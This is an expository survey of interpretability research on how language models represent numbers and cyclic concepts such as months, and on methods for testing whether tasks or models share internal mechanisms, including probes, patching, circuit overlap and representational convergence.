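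Pretrained embeddings were enough to rescue the small network, but this doesn't show that the waves in them were responsible. The embeddings also encode the size of each number, have a workable scale, and include vectors for the words in the question. Freezing them may have helped too, since the comparison network had to learn its number vectors while it learned to add. Both small networks also used the same learning rate, 0.00005, which may have been a poor choice for the one without pretrained embeddings.

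Zhou and colleagues do not report two controls that would help test whether the waves are the cause. The first would give each number the vector of another number chosen at random, which keeps the scale but destroys the order. The second would remove only the short waves. The waves are still the most plausible cause, because the networks trained from scratch lacked them and the larger of these networks made the small errors we would expect without them.

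### How closely the vectors match across models

If ordinary text produces these vectors, models from different developers should end up with similar ones. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* compares the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The vectors can't be compared directly because their lengths and axes differ from model to model, so the paper uses representational similarity analysis. Within each model, it measures how similar the vectors are for every pair of numbers, such as 7 and 8 or 7 and 70, then checks how well the resulting tables agree between two models.

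For every pair of models, the tables for numbers agreed better than the tables for 1,000 random word pieces found in every vocabulary. Some of the Phi models matched the others less well.

The paper also ranks the waves in each model's number vectors by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. With 1,000 numbers there are 500 possible frequencies, so two random sets of 63 would share only about eight. But the agreement is perfect partly because of the choice of 63, the largest cut-off at which all the models agreed. Random word pieces are also a weak control for this test, because they have no order for a wave to run along. Another large family of ordered words would have been a harder comparison.

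The wave format also appears beyond the input. The researchers built a probe out of sine waves and trained it on all layers of a model but one. It then read numbers from the remaining layer with close to 100% accuracy, except in the first and last layers. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed in a vector that the probe reads as the right answer, which corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. This can't be used to repair a model, because it requires knowing the answer beforehand, but it shows that later layers respond to numbers in this format.

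### Peaks without readable remainders

Models can share these waves without being able to use them, as Fu and colleagues found with their LSTM. They trained several kinds of network, mostly with about 300 million parameters, on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. All of them used Llama 3's tokenizer, with its 1,000 single-token numbers. If e(n) is the vector for the number n, the strength of the wave with frequency ν is the squared length of

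F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

where N is 1,000 and the period is 1/ν. A peak at period 10 is a frequency of 1/10 that is much stronger than its neighbours.

They also trained a linear probe to read the remainder after division by T, and tested it on numbers that it had not seen. Their score corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect reading. Gated DeltaNet in the table is a modern recurrent network.

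| Source of the vectors | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes | About 0% | About 0% |
| Raw number frequencies | Yes | About 0% | About 0% |

In the last row, each number's "vector" is just how often it occurs in the training text. The peaks presumably arise because people write round numbers such as 20, 50 and 100 more often than neighboring numbers. A number's frequency can show that it is round, but can't distinguish numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 4.

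Fu and colleagues call the shared peaks spectral convergence and the readable remainders geometric convergence. They also prove that strong waves don't guarantee readable remainders. Split each number into a remainder r and a block m, so that n = r + mT, and place it on a line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The table shows where five of the numbers from 0 to 24 end up for two values of B, with T = 5 and A = 1.

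| Number | r | m | Position if B = 0.1 | Position if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

When B is 0.1, each remainder has its own stretch of the line. For example, every number with remainder 3 lies between 3.0 and 3.4. When B is 1, five numbers with five different remainders lie at the same point. The best possible classifier then gets 9 of the 25 numbers right, or 36%. With 1,000 numbers it gets 20.4%, compared with 20% for guessing.

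The peak at period 5 has a power of 18.1 for both values of B. Changing B moves the average position of every remainder class by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distances between the averages, and the strength of the wave depends only on those distances. When B is 1, the neighbouring frequencies have powers of only 1.1 and 0.5, so a plot would show a clear peak even though the remainders can't be read. Fu and colleagues make B even larger in their proof. The classes then alternate along the line, and a linear classifier can do hardly better than guessing, however strong the wave is.

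Another claim in the theorem is that no linear probe can beat guessing if there is no power at period T or its harmonics. This is true of logistic regression, the linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, but not of all linear probes. For example, if the numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 are all at 0, then even and odd numbers have the same average position, so there is no power at period 2. A cut at −0.5 still sorts five of the six correctly. Logistic regression can't beat guessing here because its best fit ignores the positions.

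The number vectors in these models have 1,024 dimensions, so a probe can search for a direction that separates the class averages widely relative to the spread within each class. Even in the best direction, the LSTM's ratio of separation to spread is about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's, although its wave at period 10 is stronger. The LSTM's number vectors vary so much for other reasons that the classes overlap.

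A low probe score can also mislead, because a remainder that one kind of probe reads poorly may still be present in the model. For the transformer, κ is 85.4% at T = 10 but only 63.5% at T = 5, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5. The information must therefore be there, but numbers ending in 3 and in 8, which both leave 3, probably form two separate groups that a linear probe can't easily combine.

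Fu and colleagues studied eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. In all eight, they could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. The last decimal digit determines these remainders. Results for other divisors T varied more between models. For T = 3, κ was no better than guessing in GPT-2, 34.3% in the Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters, and 99.8% in Llama 3 8B. For T = 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84.4%.

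### Which features of the text matter

To find out where readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the same text. In some, they let the model see at most one, two or eight numbers at a time. In others, they cut the text into short windows. In another, they replaced each document's numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, which keeps typical number sequences but separates them from the words around them. In the most drastic version, they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency.

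| Training text | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers in view | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Only 1 number in view | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random | About 0% |

All these models had nearly the same peaks, even the one trained on random numbers. The frequencies of the numbers are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but a model must be trained on numbers in context before a probe can recover their remainders.

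The words around a number seem to be especially useful. A model that never saw two numbers together still reached 45.0%, while one that saw realistic sequences of numbers among the wrong words reached only 28.8%. A model limited to windows of two tokens still reached 40.6%. One obvious clue in English at that distance is the endings in 21st, 22nd and 23rd, which mostly depend on the last digit. Nobody has tested whether models learn from these endings.

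Having several numbers in context at once also helps, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate this effect. Fu and colleagues kept numbers apart by blocking attention at the midpoint between them, so in text with many numbers the model also had fewer words of context.

The difference affects how quickly a model learns to add. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the two models to add numbers of up to six or nine digits, the one trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. This comparison is fairer than Zhou and colleagues' in one respect, because both models had already trained on the same amount of text. But both kept all their pretrained weights, so the inner layers may account for part of the advantage.

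### Architecture and optimiser

Networks trained on the same text don't all develop readable remainders. Fu and colleagues compared two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. With Muon, a recent optimiser, κ for T = 10 was 85.4% in the transformer and 77.8% in Gated DeltaNet. With AdamW, the more usual choice, it was 72.1% and 69.7%. In Mamba-2, another recurrent design, κ was higher with AdamW (80.1%) than with Muon (76.7%). The peaks were nearly the same in every case.

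The LSTM failed because it lacked residual connections like those in a transformer. When Fu and colleagues added them, κ rose from about 0% to 85% for T = 2 and 39% for T = 10. Reducing the original network from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Recurrent networks can evidently learn these vectors from text. The original LSTM may just have trained poorly, since the waves in its number vectors closely resemble those in the raw frequencies.

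Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words near it, fell in between, reaching 29.3% on the same text. The transformer limited to one number at a time did better, so predicting the next token extracts more from the words around a number than word2vec does.

### Adding with one token or several

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, training on sums alone produced the same waves only when numbers took several tokens. They trained transformers from random weights on additions of up to nine digits, with three digits per token. With both optimisers, the number vectors developed clear peaks, and a probe could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

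Each three-digit token has to wrap around at 1,000. To add 417,862 and 305,591, the model adds the last three digits of each number, 862 + 591 = 1,453, so the last token is 453 with 1 to carry. The first token is 417 + 305 + 1 = 723. The last token would also be 453 if the last parts added up to 453, so when choosing it the network has to treat totals that differ by 1,000 as the same. This happens automatically if numbers are placed on a circle that repeats every 1,000, but not if they are placed on a straight line. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 also return to their starting point after 1,000 steps, because those numbers divide 1,000.

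In the other experiment, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each fitted into a single token and no sum wrapped around. The results varied with the optimiser and the random seed, but remainders stayed unreadable. With AdamW, one run suddenly learned to solve new sums and the other never did. This would also explain why Zhou and colleagues found no short waves in the networks they trained from scratch, whose sums all fitted into single tokens. The one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues also used single tokens, but its sums wrapped around at 113, and it learned circles.

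The two experiments also differ in how often sums repeat. Only about 500,000 sums have a total below 1,000, and the model saw each one roughly 1,000 times, which encourages memorisation. Longer numbers allow an almost endless supply of different sums. Fu and colleagues partly addressed this difference by training on the same six-digit additions with two tokenizers, and only the one that split numbers into groups of three digits produced waves and readable remainders. But the other tokenizer needs up to a million number vectors, so each gets very little training. A better control would keep single tokens and the same 500,000 pairs, but add the pairs whose totals exceed 999 and let those totals wrap around.

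The number base determines which periods appear. After training on six-digit addition in base 10, a probe could read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 from the network. In base 15 it could read those for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 it could read none, and the network's peaks lay at irregular periods. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so a network can compute two easy remainders separately and combine them, whereas 16 is not the product of two smaller numbers with no common divisor. This may explain which remainders a probe can read, but it can't be a general condition for circles, because networks that add modulo 113 also form them, and 113 is prime. The base-16 network may well add using circles whose periods don't match the remainders tested.

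### Circles for weekdays and months

Other words with a cyclic order have similar vectors. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* adds that a sine-wave probe fitted to all but one of the months, or all but one of the days, can usually place the missing one. In each of six models, the probe placed 11 of 12 months and 6 of 7 days correctly, missing only January and Monday.

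Nobody trained these models to do arithmetic with months, so the circle needs another source. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur together. For two words i and j, their measure is approximately

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where P(i, j) is the probability that the words occur near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. It is positive when the words occur together more often than chance. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

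A simplified example with four seasons shows how a circle follows. Suppose that, after we subtract the average, M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. These vectors have exactly those dot products:

spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0), winter (0, −1).

They lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only how often words occur together. The result depends on a symmetry: M must depend on how far apart two seasons are, not on which seasons they are. For twelve months with the same symmetry, Karkada and colleagues show that the vector for month m consists of pairs of waves,

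a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

If months that are further apart occur together less often, slow waves have the largest amplitudes. The first pair of waves, which completes one cycle a year, then dominates and forms the circle.

Real text comes close to this symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in how strongly they were associated. The predicted positions matched the learned vectors with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months. They also extended the theory to other symmetries and found that chords in Bach's chorales follow it closely, with a cosine of 0.98, so this kind of geometry can arise without a language model or human language.

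When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the month vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August"), and a handful of them was enough to recover the order. This redundancy would help explain why different models, trained on different text, learn the same circle.

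The proofs cover word embeddings but not transformers, which can adjust a word's vector to its context. Karkada and colleagues also observe the predicted shapes in large language models, but the theory doesn't cover that result. The theory explains months more easily than numbers. When co-occurrence falls smoothly with the distance between numbers, it favours long waves, which would account for vectors that track a number's size. Short waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 require some numbers to be used differently from their neighbours in text, as round numbers are, and then the symmetry no longer holds exactly.

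A model can also arrange the weekdays in a circle in calendar order without using the space between them. The 2024 paper concluded that the circles represent time continuously, partly because a phrase such as "early evening" shifts a weekday's vector slightly towards a neighbouring day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the vectors by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them by similar amounts, while neighbouring days lay 44° to 60° apart. Moving a weekday's vector along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In early layers, the model seems to represent the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

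### Similar vectors and different methods

Models with the same number vectors need not add in the same way. The peaks are not necessary for addition, since GPT-2-XL trained from scratch solved 94% of its sums without them. Nor are they sufficient, since a list of number frequencies has them and cannot add. Readable remainders are more informative because later layers can use them, and the rescue experiment suggests that networks do so when the remainders are available. But several methods could use the same remainders, including rotating around a circle and looking up pairs of last digits in a table.

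Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to work out which month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The natural method for a model that places the months on a circle would be to turn halfway round it. But the sum forms in layer 18 at the last token of the question, where a probe can't yet find a circle of months for the answer. That circle appears only in layers 22 to 25.

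They tested this by copying the relevant part of the model's activity from one prompt into another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied it from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the plain sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It gave 9 and 21 as different answers, although both correspond to September. The model had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month. For questions it had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the copied activity gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases.

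The sum uses the waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, not 12. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in that layer, that help compute it for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Probes trained only on ordinary addition could also steer the answers to calendar questions. However, the researchers had to strengthen the waves tenfold, so other components probably contribute.

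This seems to contradict *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which concludes that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to add days and months. The models studied are not identical, but both findings could be true of the same model. Suppose a model is asked which month is six months after August, and its later layers read the month from the circle and convert it to a number. Moving August to September on the circle would then change the answer from February to March, whether the model adds by rotating along the circle or by adding 6 to 9. Intervening on the circle therefore shows that the model reads it, but finding out how the model adds requires intervening where it combines the two inputs.

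## How to test whether two tasks or models share a mechanism

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't rotate that circle to work out which month is six months after August. So finding a structure that could solve a task doesn't show that the model uses it, and two models with the same structure may still solve the task differently. Some tests only compare vectors, while others, called interventions, switch off or swap parts of a network and measure how its answers change. Interventions rule out more false positives, but they take more work and still need a good control task.

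### Comparing and translating vectors

The cheapest test compares the internal vectors of two models on the same n inputs. Put model A's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and model B's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average row from each. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no direction in one set correlates with any direction in the other.

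Unrelated vectors can score high when there are too few inputs. For random vectors with d dimensions and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.91 for 100. Shuffling the rows of Y and recalculating the score gives a baseline for real vectors.

A score far above the baseline can still reflect something trivial about the inputs. If text length accounts for most of the variation in both sets of vectors, the two networks will look alike whatever else they compute. Networks can also share a pattern that only one of them can use. For example, Fu and colleagues' LSTM has the Fourier peaks but no readable remainders.

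A probe tests whether a model's vectors encode one property, such as a sum. To compare two tasks, one trains a linear classifier to predict the sum from the model's vectors on task A, then applies it to task B without further training. High accuracy on task B means that the model encodes the sum along similar directions in both tasks. A classifier with many input dimensions can learn almost any labels, so one should also train probes on arbitrary labels and on an untrained network. But these controls don't show that the model uses the property.

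A crosscoder breaks the vectors of two models into one common list of features. For each input, it calculates how active each feature is, fᵢ, and uses the same activations to rebuild both vectors:

x_A ≈ Σ fᵢaᵢ and x_B ≈ Σ fᵢbᵢ.

Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active at a time. If aᵢ and bᵢ are both long, both models have feature i. If one is close to zero, only the other model has it. The method can find shared features that nobody thought to probe for. However, it can also merge two separate features that usually occur together, because the training penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Both models might also have a feature for numbers ending in 6 but use it differently, one to add and the other only to predict page numbers.

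Stitching tests whether one model can use another's vectors. Researchers join the early layers of model A to the late layers of model B, freeze both, and train only a linear map between them. If the combined network does nearly as well as B, A's vectors contain what B's late layers need, in a form a linear map can translate.

The map itself may account for too much of the result, though. If A has already reached an answer by the layer where its part ends, the map only has to translate each answer into a vector that B's later layers recognise, even if the two models would have reached that answer differently. Repeating the test with an untrained A shows how much the map and B achieve without A's training. Lu and colleagues showed with their frozen networks that small trained parts can achieve a lot even around random layers.

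### Switching parts off and moving activity between tasks

Ablation compares two tasks by switching off each component of the model in turn, measuring how much accuracy falls on each task, and checking whether the same components matter for both. Cross-task patching goes further by copying a component's activity from a run on one task into a run on the other. Researchers can then predict precisely what the new answer should be, as in Feucht and colleagues' experiment with sums and months.

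Patching too late in the network can mislead, because the activations there may already contain the finished answer, which would carry over even if the model had computed it in two different ways.

Here is an invented example of how to interpret shared components. A model has 144 attention heads, and ablation shows that tasks A and B each rely on 20 of them. Twelve heads are on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

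20 × 20 / 144 ≈ 2.8,

and an overlap of 12 or more would occur about once in ten million cases, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

But suppose that 12 heads matter for every task, perhaps because later layers can't work without their output. Any two tasks then share those 12. The other eight heads on each list come from the remaining 132 and add about 8 × 8 / 132 ≈ 0.5 shared heads by chance. We would expect an overlap of about 12.5 even if A and B shared no task-specific mechanism.

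A third task, C, can separate these explanations. It should have the same layout, length and type of answer as A and B, and be about as hard for the model. But it should not need the operation that A and B supposedly share. If A and B both involve adding two numbers, C could show the same numbers and ask for the larger one.

If C also needs all 12 heads, the overlap is no evidence of a shared way to add. If C needs only one of them, the other 11 are good candidates for a shared addition mechanism. For results in between, one can exclude C's heads and count the overlap again. For example, if C relies on 20 heads, with ten among the 12 and none elsewhere on the two lists, then A and B are left with ten heads each out of 124, and share two. Chance alone would give an average overlap of 0.8, and an overlap of two or more about one time in five.

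The control task shows whether the heads are specific to A and B, but not whether they perform the same computation in both. Testing that would require patching their activity from one task into the other.

A shared answer format can cause the same confusion. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a symbolic task also influenced answers to a version in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the paper could not distinguish a shared way of weighing evidence from a shared way of producing the answer.

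### Two word puzzles in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the name task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, followed by "Robert gave a ring to", and must continue with "Matthew". In the colour task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them.

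The researchers traced both circuits backwards from the output by replacing the activity of attention heads with activity from altered prompts. The circuits have 29 and 28 heads out of 384, and they share 25. Two unrelated circuits of this size would share about two heads by chance.

In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later heads copy one of the candidates into the answer. The tasks differ mainly in what happens between these steps. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task three other heads steer them towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the three colour-task heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers had no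 effect.

The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. That increase alone is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because steering the model away from the wrong colours also gives it some information about the right one. Later heads also changed as expected from the name circuit, which is more convincing evidence.

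For contrast, the paper uses a circuit that another group found in the smaller GPT-2 for judging which numbers are greater than a given one. This circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the name circuit in that model. So GPT-2 does not use one set of heads for everything, but the comparison can't show how specific the shared circuit is, since the number task doesn't require copying a word from a list. Merullo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two tasks with the shared circuit both use a general procedure for choosing among candidates in the prompt.

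### The same sums in numerals and words

A person who can solve "2 + 5" can also solve "two plus five". To find out whether language models use the same components for both, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models on additions and subtractions in four formats. They compared pairs of prompts such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for one answer over the other. In each format, the top 1% of neurons counted as the circuit. They measured the overlap of two circuits as

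J = (neurons in both circuits) / (neurons in at least one).

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two unrelated sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005, so all three values are far above chance. But an overlap of 0.145 means the English circuit shares only about a quarter of its neurons with the numeral circuit.

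Models with more overlap were better at sums in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the correlation was not significant for Italian. Within a model, the more a worded problem engaged the numeral circuit, the more likely the answer was to be right. When the problem barely engaged the circuit, the answer was almost always wrong, but strong engagement did not guarantee a right answer.

The overlap may partly reflect how well the model reads number words rather than how it adds. A model that can't interpret an Italian number word will get the sum wrong and also fail to activate its addition circuit. de Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what the shared neurons compute. Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as the circuit did in English, and clearly better in Spanish and Italian.

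In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used control tasks to separate reading from calculating. Given "2 * 1 + 3", a model either had to calculate the result or write the expression out in words. In the five models they studied, the circuits for calculating were similar whether the expression used numerals or number words. Calculating the result and writing out the same expression required different circuits, so the input alone does not determine which components the model uses.

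They also tested whether the circuit for one task is enough to perform another. They ran the model on a normal prompt for task A, but on every connection outside task B's circuit they substituted the signal from an altered prompt with a different answer. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, then

faithfulness = (m with B's circuit − m on the altered prompt) / (m on the normal prompt − m on the altered prompt),

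averaged over prompts. A value of 1 means that B's circuit is enough for A, and 0 means that it doesn't help. By this test, arithmetic and linguistic circuits were largely separate. This was true even for tasks that involve similar nesting, such as finding which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and finding the innermost phrase of a short sentence.

Faithfulness has its own weaknesses. If the normal and altered prompts produce nearly the same preference, the denominator is small and the score can be misleadingly large. The test copies only a list of connections from one task to the other, not the activity on them, so a high score shows that the same components are enough for both tasks, but they might compute different things in each.

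The two studies give different impressions of how much numerals and number words share, but their findings need not conflict. Kisako and colleagues compared connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, while de Varda and colleagues compared individual neurons. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP layer but use mostly different neurons within it.

The measured overlap also depends on the size of the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. The three lists overlapped most when they included only a compact set of top neurons, and less when they included more. The paper argues that if the overlap came from a large pool of general-purpose neurons, it would have kept rising as the lists grew. But a small pool of general-purpose neurons would produce the same peak, so this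 result still needs a control task without arithmetic.

### Learning to add longer numbers from a related task

If two tasks share a mechanism, practice on one might extend what a model can do on the other. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. The models failed on longer numbers. But models that also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits could often add numbers of about that length, even though their addition training still stopped at 16 digits.

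The same thing happened when the longer task was adding without carries, combined with marking where carries occur. A control task that had the layout of addition but only required copying the first number gave no such benefit, so exposure to long inputs is not enough. However, results depended heavily on the random starting weights, even with the same data, and accuracy on the longer sums fluctuated widely during training.

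To look for shared heads, Cai and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 36 attention heads with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. This gave one map of the heads important for addition and another for subtraction. The maps became more alike when the model got better at long additions, and less alike when it got worse. They found the same relation in tasks that manipulate strings of letters, but not in the copying control.

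Some of this relation could come from the measurement itself. If the researchers measured accuracy on long sums, a model that can't yet solve them has no accuracy to lose, so its map for addition would be almost blank and differ from its map for subtraction. A better test would switch off the heads that matter for long subtractions and check whether accuracy falls more on long additions than on short ones.

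Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text and code, to do reversed addition and to find the shortest path through a maze. Checkpoints from later in pretraining did better on inputs longer than those in the fine-tuning data. The maze task used newly added tokens, so the model can't have learned the format in pretraining. This is another case of transfer from text to a very different task, but the experiment doesn't show which mechanism carried over.

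### One addition module for direct and indirect inputs

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) could follow a shared computation from beginning to end because their network is tiny. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by one MLP layer, and learns to add modulo 59. The numbers appear either directly, as in 17 + 32, or through variables, as in "b = 17" followed by b + 32.

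The researchers excluded about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form. For example, if they excluded 1 + 3, they also excluded c + 3 whenever c stood for 1. The network still solved 99.4% of sums with these pairs. It also solved 99.6% of sums in which a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training.

With variables, the network uses a modified induction head. The first attention layer links each value to its variable, and the second brings the right values to the last token, where the MLP layer adds them. Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors that enter the MLP layer. Their cosine similarity was close to 1 for direct and indirect versions of the same sum, and much lower for different sums. An MLP layer always gives the same output for the same input, so nearly identical inputs mean it performs nearly the same computation.

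As a further check, they bypassed the search for variables and passed the two numbers straight through the second attention layer's value weights to the MLP layer. This isolated part of the network gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs. The order of learning is also consistent with a shared mechanism, since the network first learned to add numbers given directly and later learned to pass the values of variables to the mechanism it already had.

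This is the clearest demonstration of a shared mechanism among these studies, because it identifies both the component and the information that enters it. However, the network had only one MLP layer, so the addition had to happen there. A large language model could add in several separate ways. The detailed analysis also covers only one training run, although a second run had similar jumps in accuracy.

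### Whether fine-tuning replaces a mechanism or covers it

One can also compare a model with its earlier version. When fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, the old mechanism may be gone, or it may remain with a small addition. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small transformers with known abilities. They trained some of these models and built others directly from a program.

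Jain and colleagues took a model that could count how often one symbol (say, a) occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count another (say, b). In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's was always the number of a's plus a constant, so the model could succeed by counting a's as before and adding the constant. They call such a small addition a wrapper.

Several tests suggested that fine-tuning rarely removed the old ability when that ability was relevant to the new task. A linear probe could still read the old answer from the model's vectors. Either pruning a few weights or neurons or training for a few steps on the original data brought back the old behaviour.

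Fast relearning is weak evidence by itself that a model kept an ability, because networks can also learn a task quickly after training on something unrelated. Researchers have to compare the relearning speed with that of a model that never had the ability. Restoring the ability by pruning is more convincing, since removing a few weights is unlikely to create a way to count. But if researchers choose the weights by looking for ones whose removal restores the old behaviour, the selection is itself a mild form of training.

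The finding concerns fine-tuning with a small learning rate on tasks where the model already has a useful ability. Jain and colleagues also report supporting results for language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Neither setting covers the large changes a network may need when it moves from training on brackets to training on English.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

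Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim, about all capable models instead of pairs of tasks. They argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, their internal representations converge, even across different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are different shadows of the same world, so good models of either should arrive at similar representations of it.

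Huh and colleagues gave photographs to image models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found the nearest neighbours in each model and measured the share that the two models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is still well above chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.01 if each item had ten neighbours among 1,000. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score of 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

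Their theoretical argument uses the same measure of co-occurrence as Karkada and colleagues' account of months. In an idealised world, models that learn which observations occur together end up with vectors whose similarities match that measure, whether the observations are images or words. The hypothesis is therefore a version of the shared-statistics explanation. It predicts similar vectors but doesn't imply that a language model and an image model process them in the same way.

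Images and text do not contain the same information. A photograph shows details that no caption mentions, and a sentence about freedom of speech has no equivalent photograph. Huh and colleagues accept this objection and limit the claim to data that share enough information.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić raise another objection, that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this with shuffled baselines, most of the convergence disappeared on measures of overall geometry such as CKA, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. They therefore propose the narrower hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

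Jha, Zhang and colleagues support a stronger version in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They learned to translate between the vectors of different text models without any examples of the same text in both, which would be very hard if the two sets of vectors did not have similar shapes. But their main evidence comes from text models, which may be similar because their training texts are, so it gives less support for convergence between text and unrelated data.

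### A common subspace of weights

Kaushik and colleagues make a claim about the weights, which is closer to Numendil's parameter-space conjecture. They take the corresponding weight matrices from many models with the same architecture, find the directions that account for most of the variation, and discard the rest. They then rebuild a model's weights from these directions alone. If a model that wasn't used to find the directions still works after being rebuilt, the directions must capture much of what makes it work.

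| Models used to find the directions | Score of unseen models | Score after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 vision transformers | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 image networks trained from scratch | 81.0% | 77.9% |
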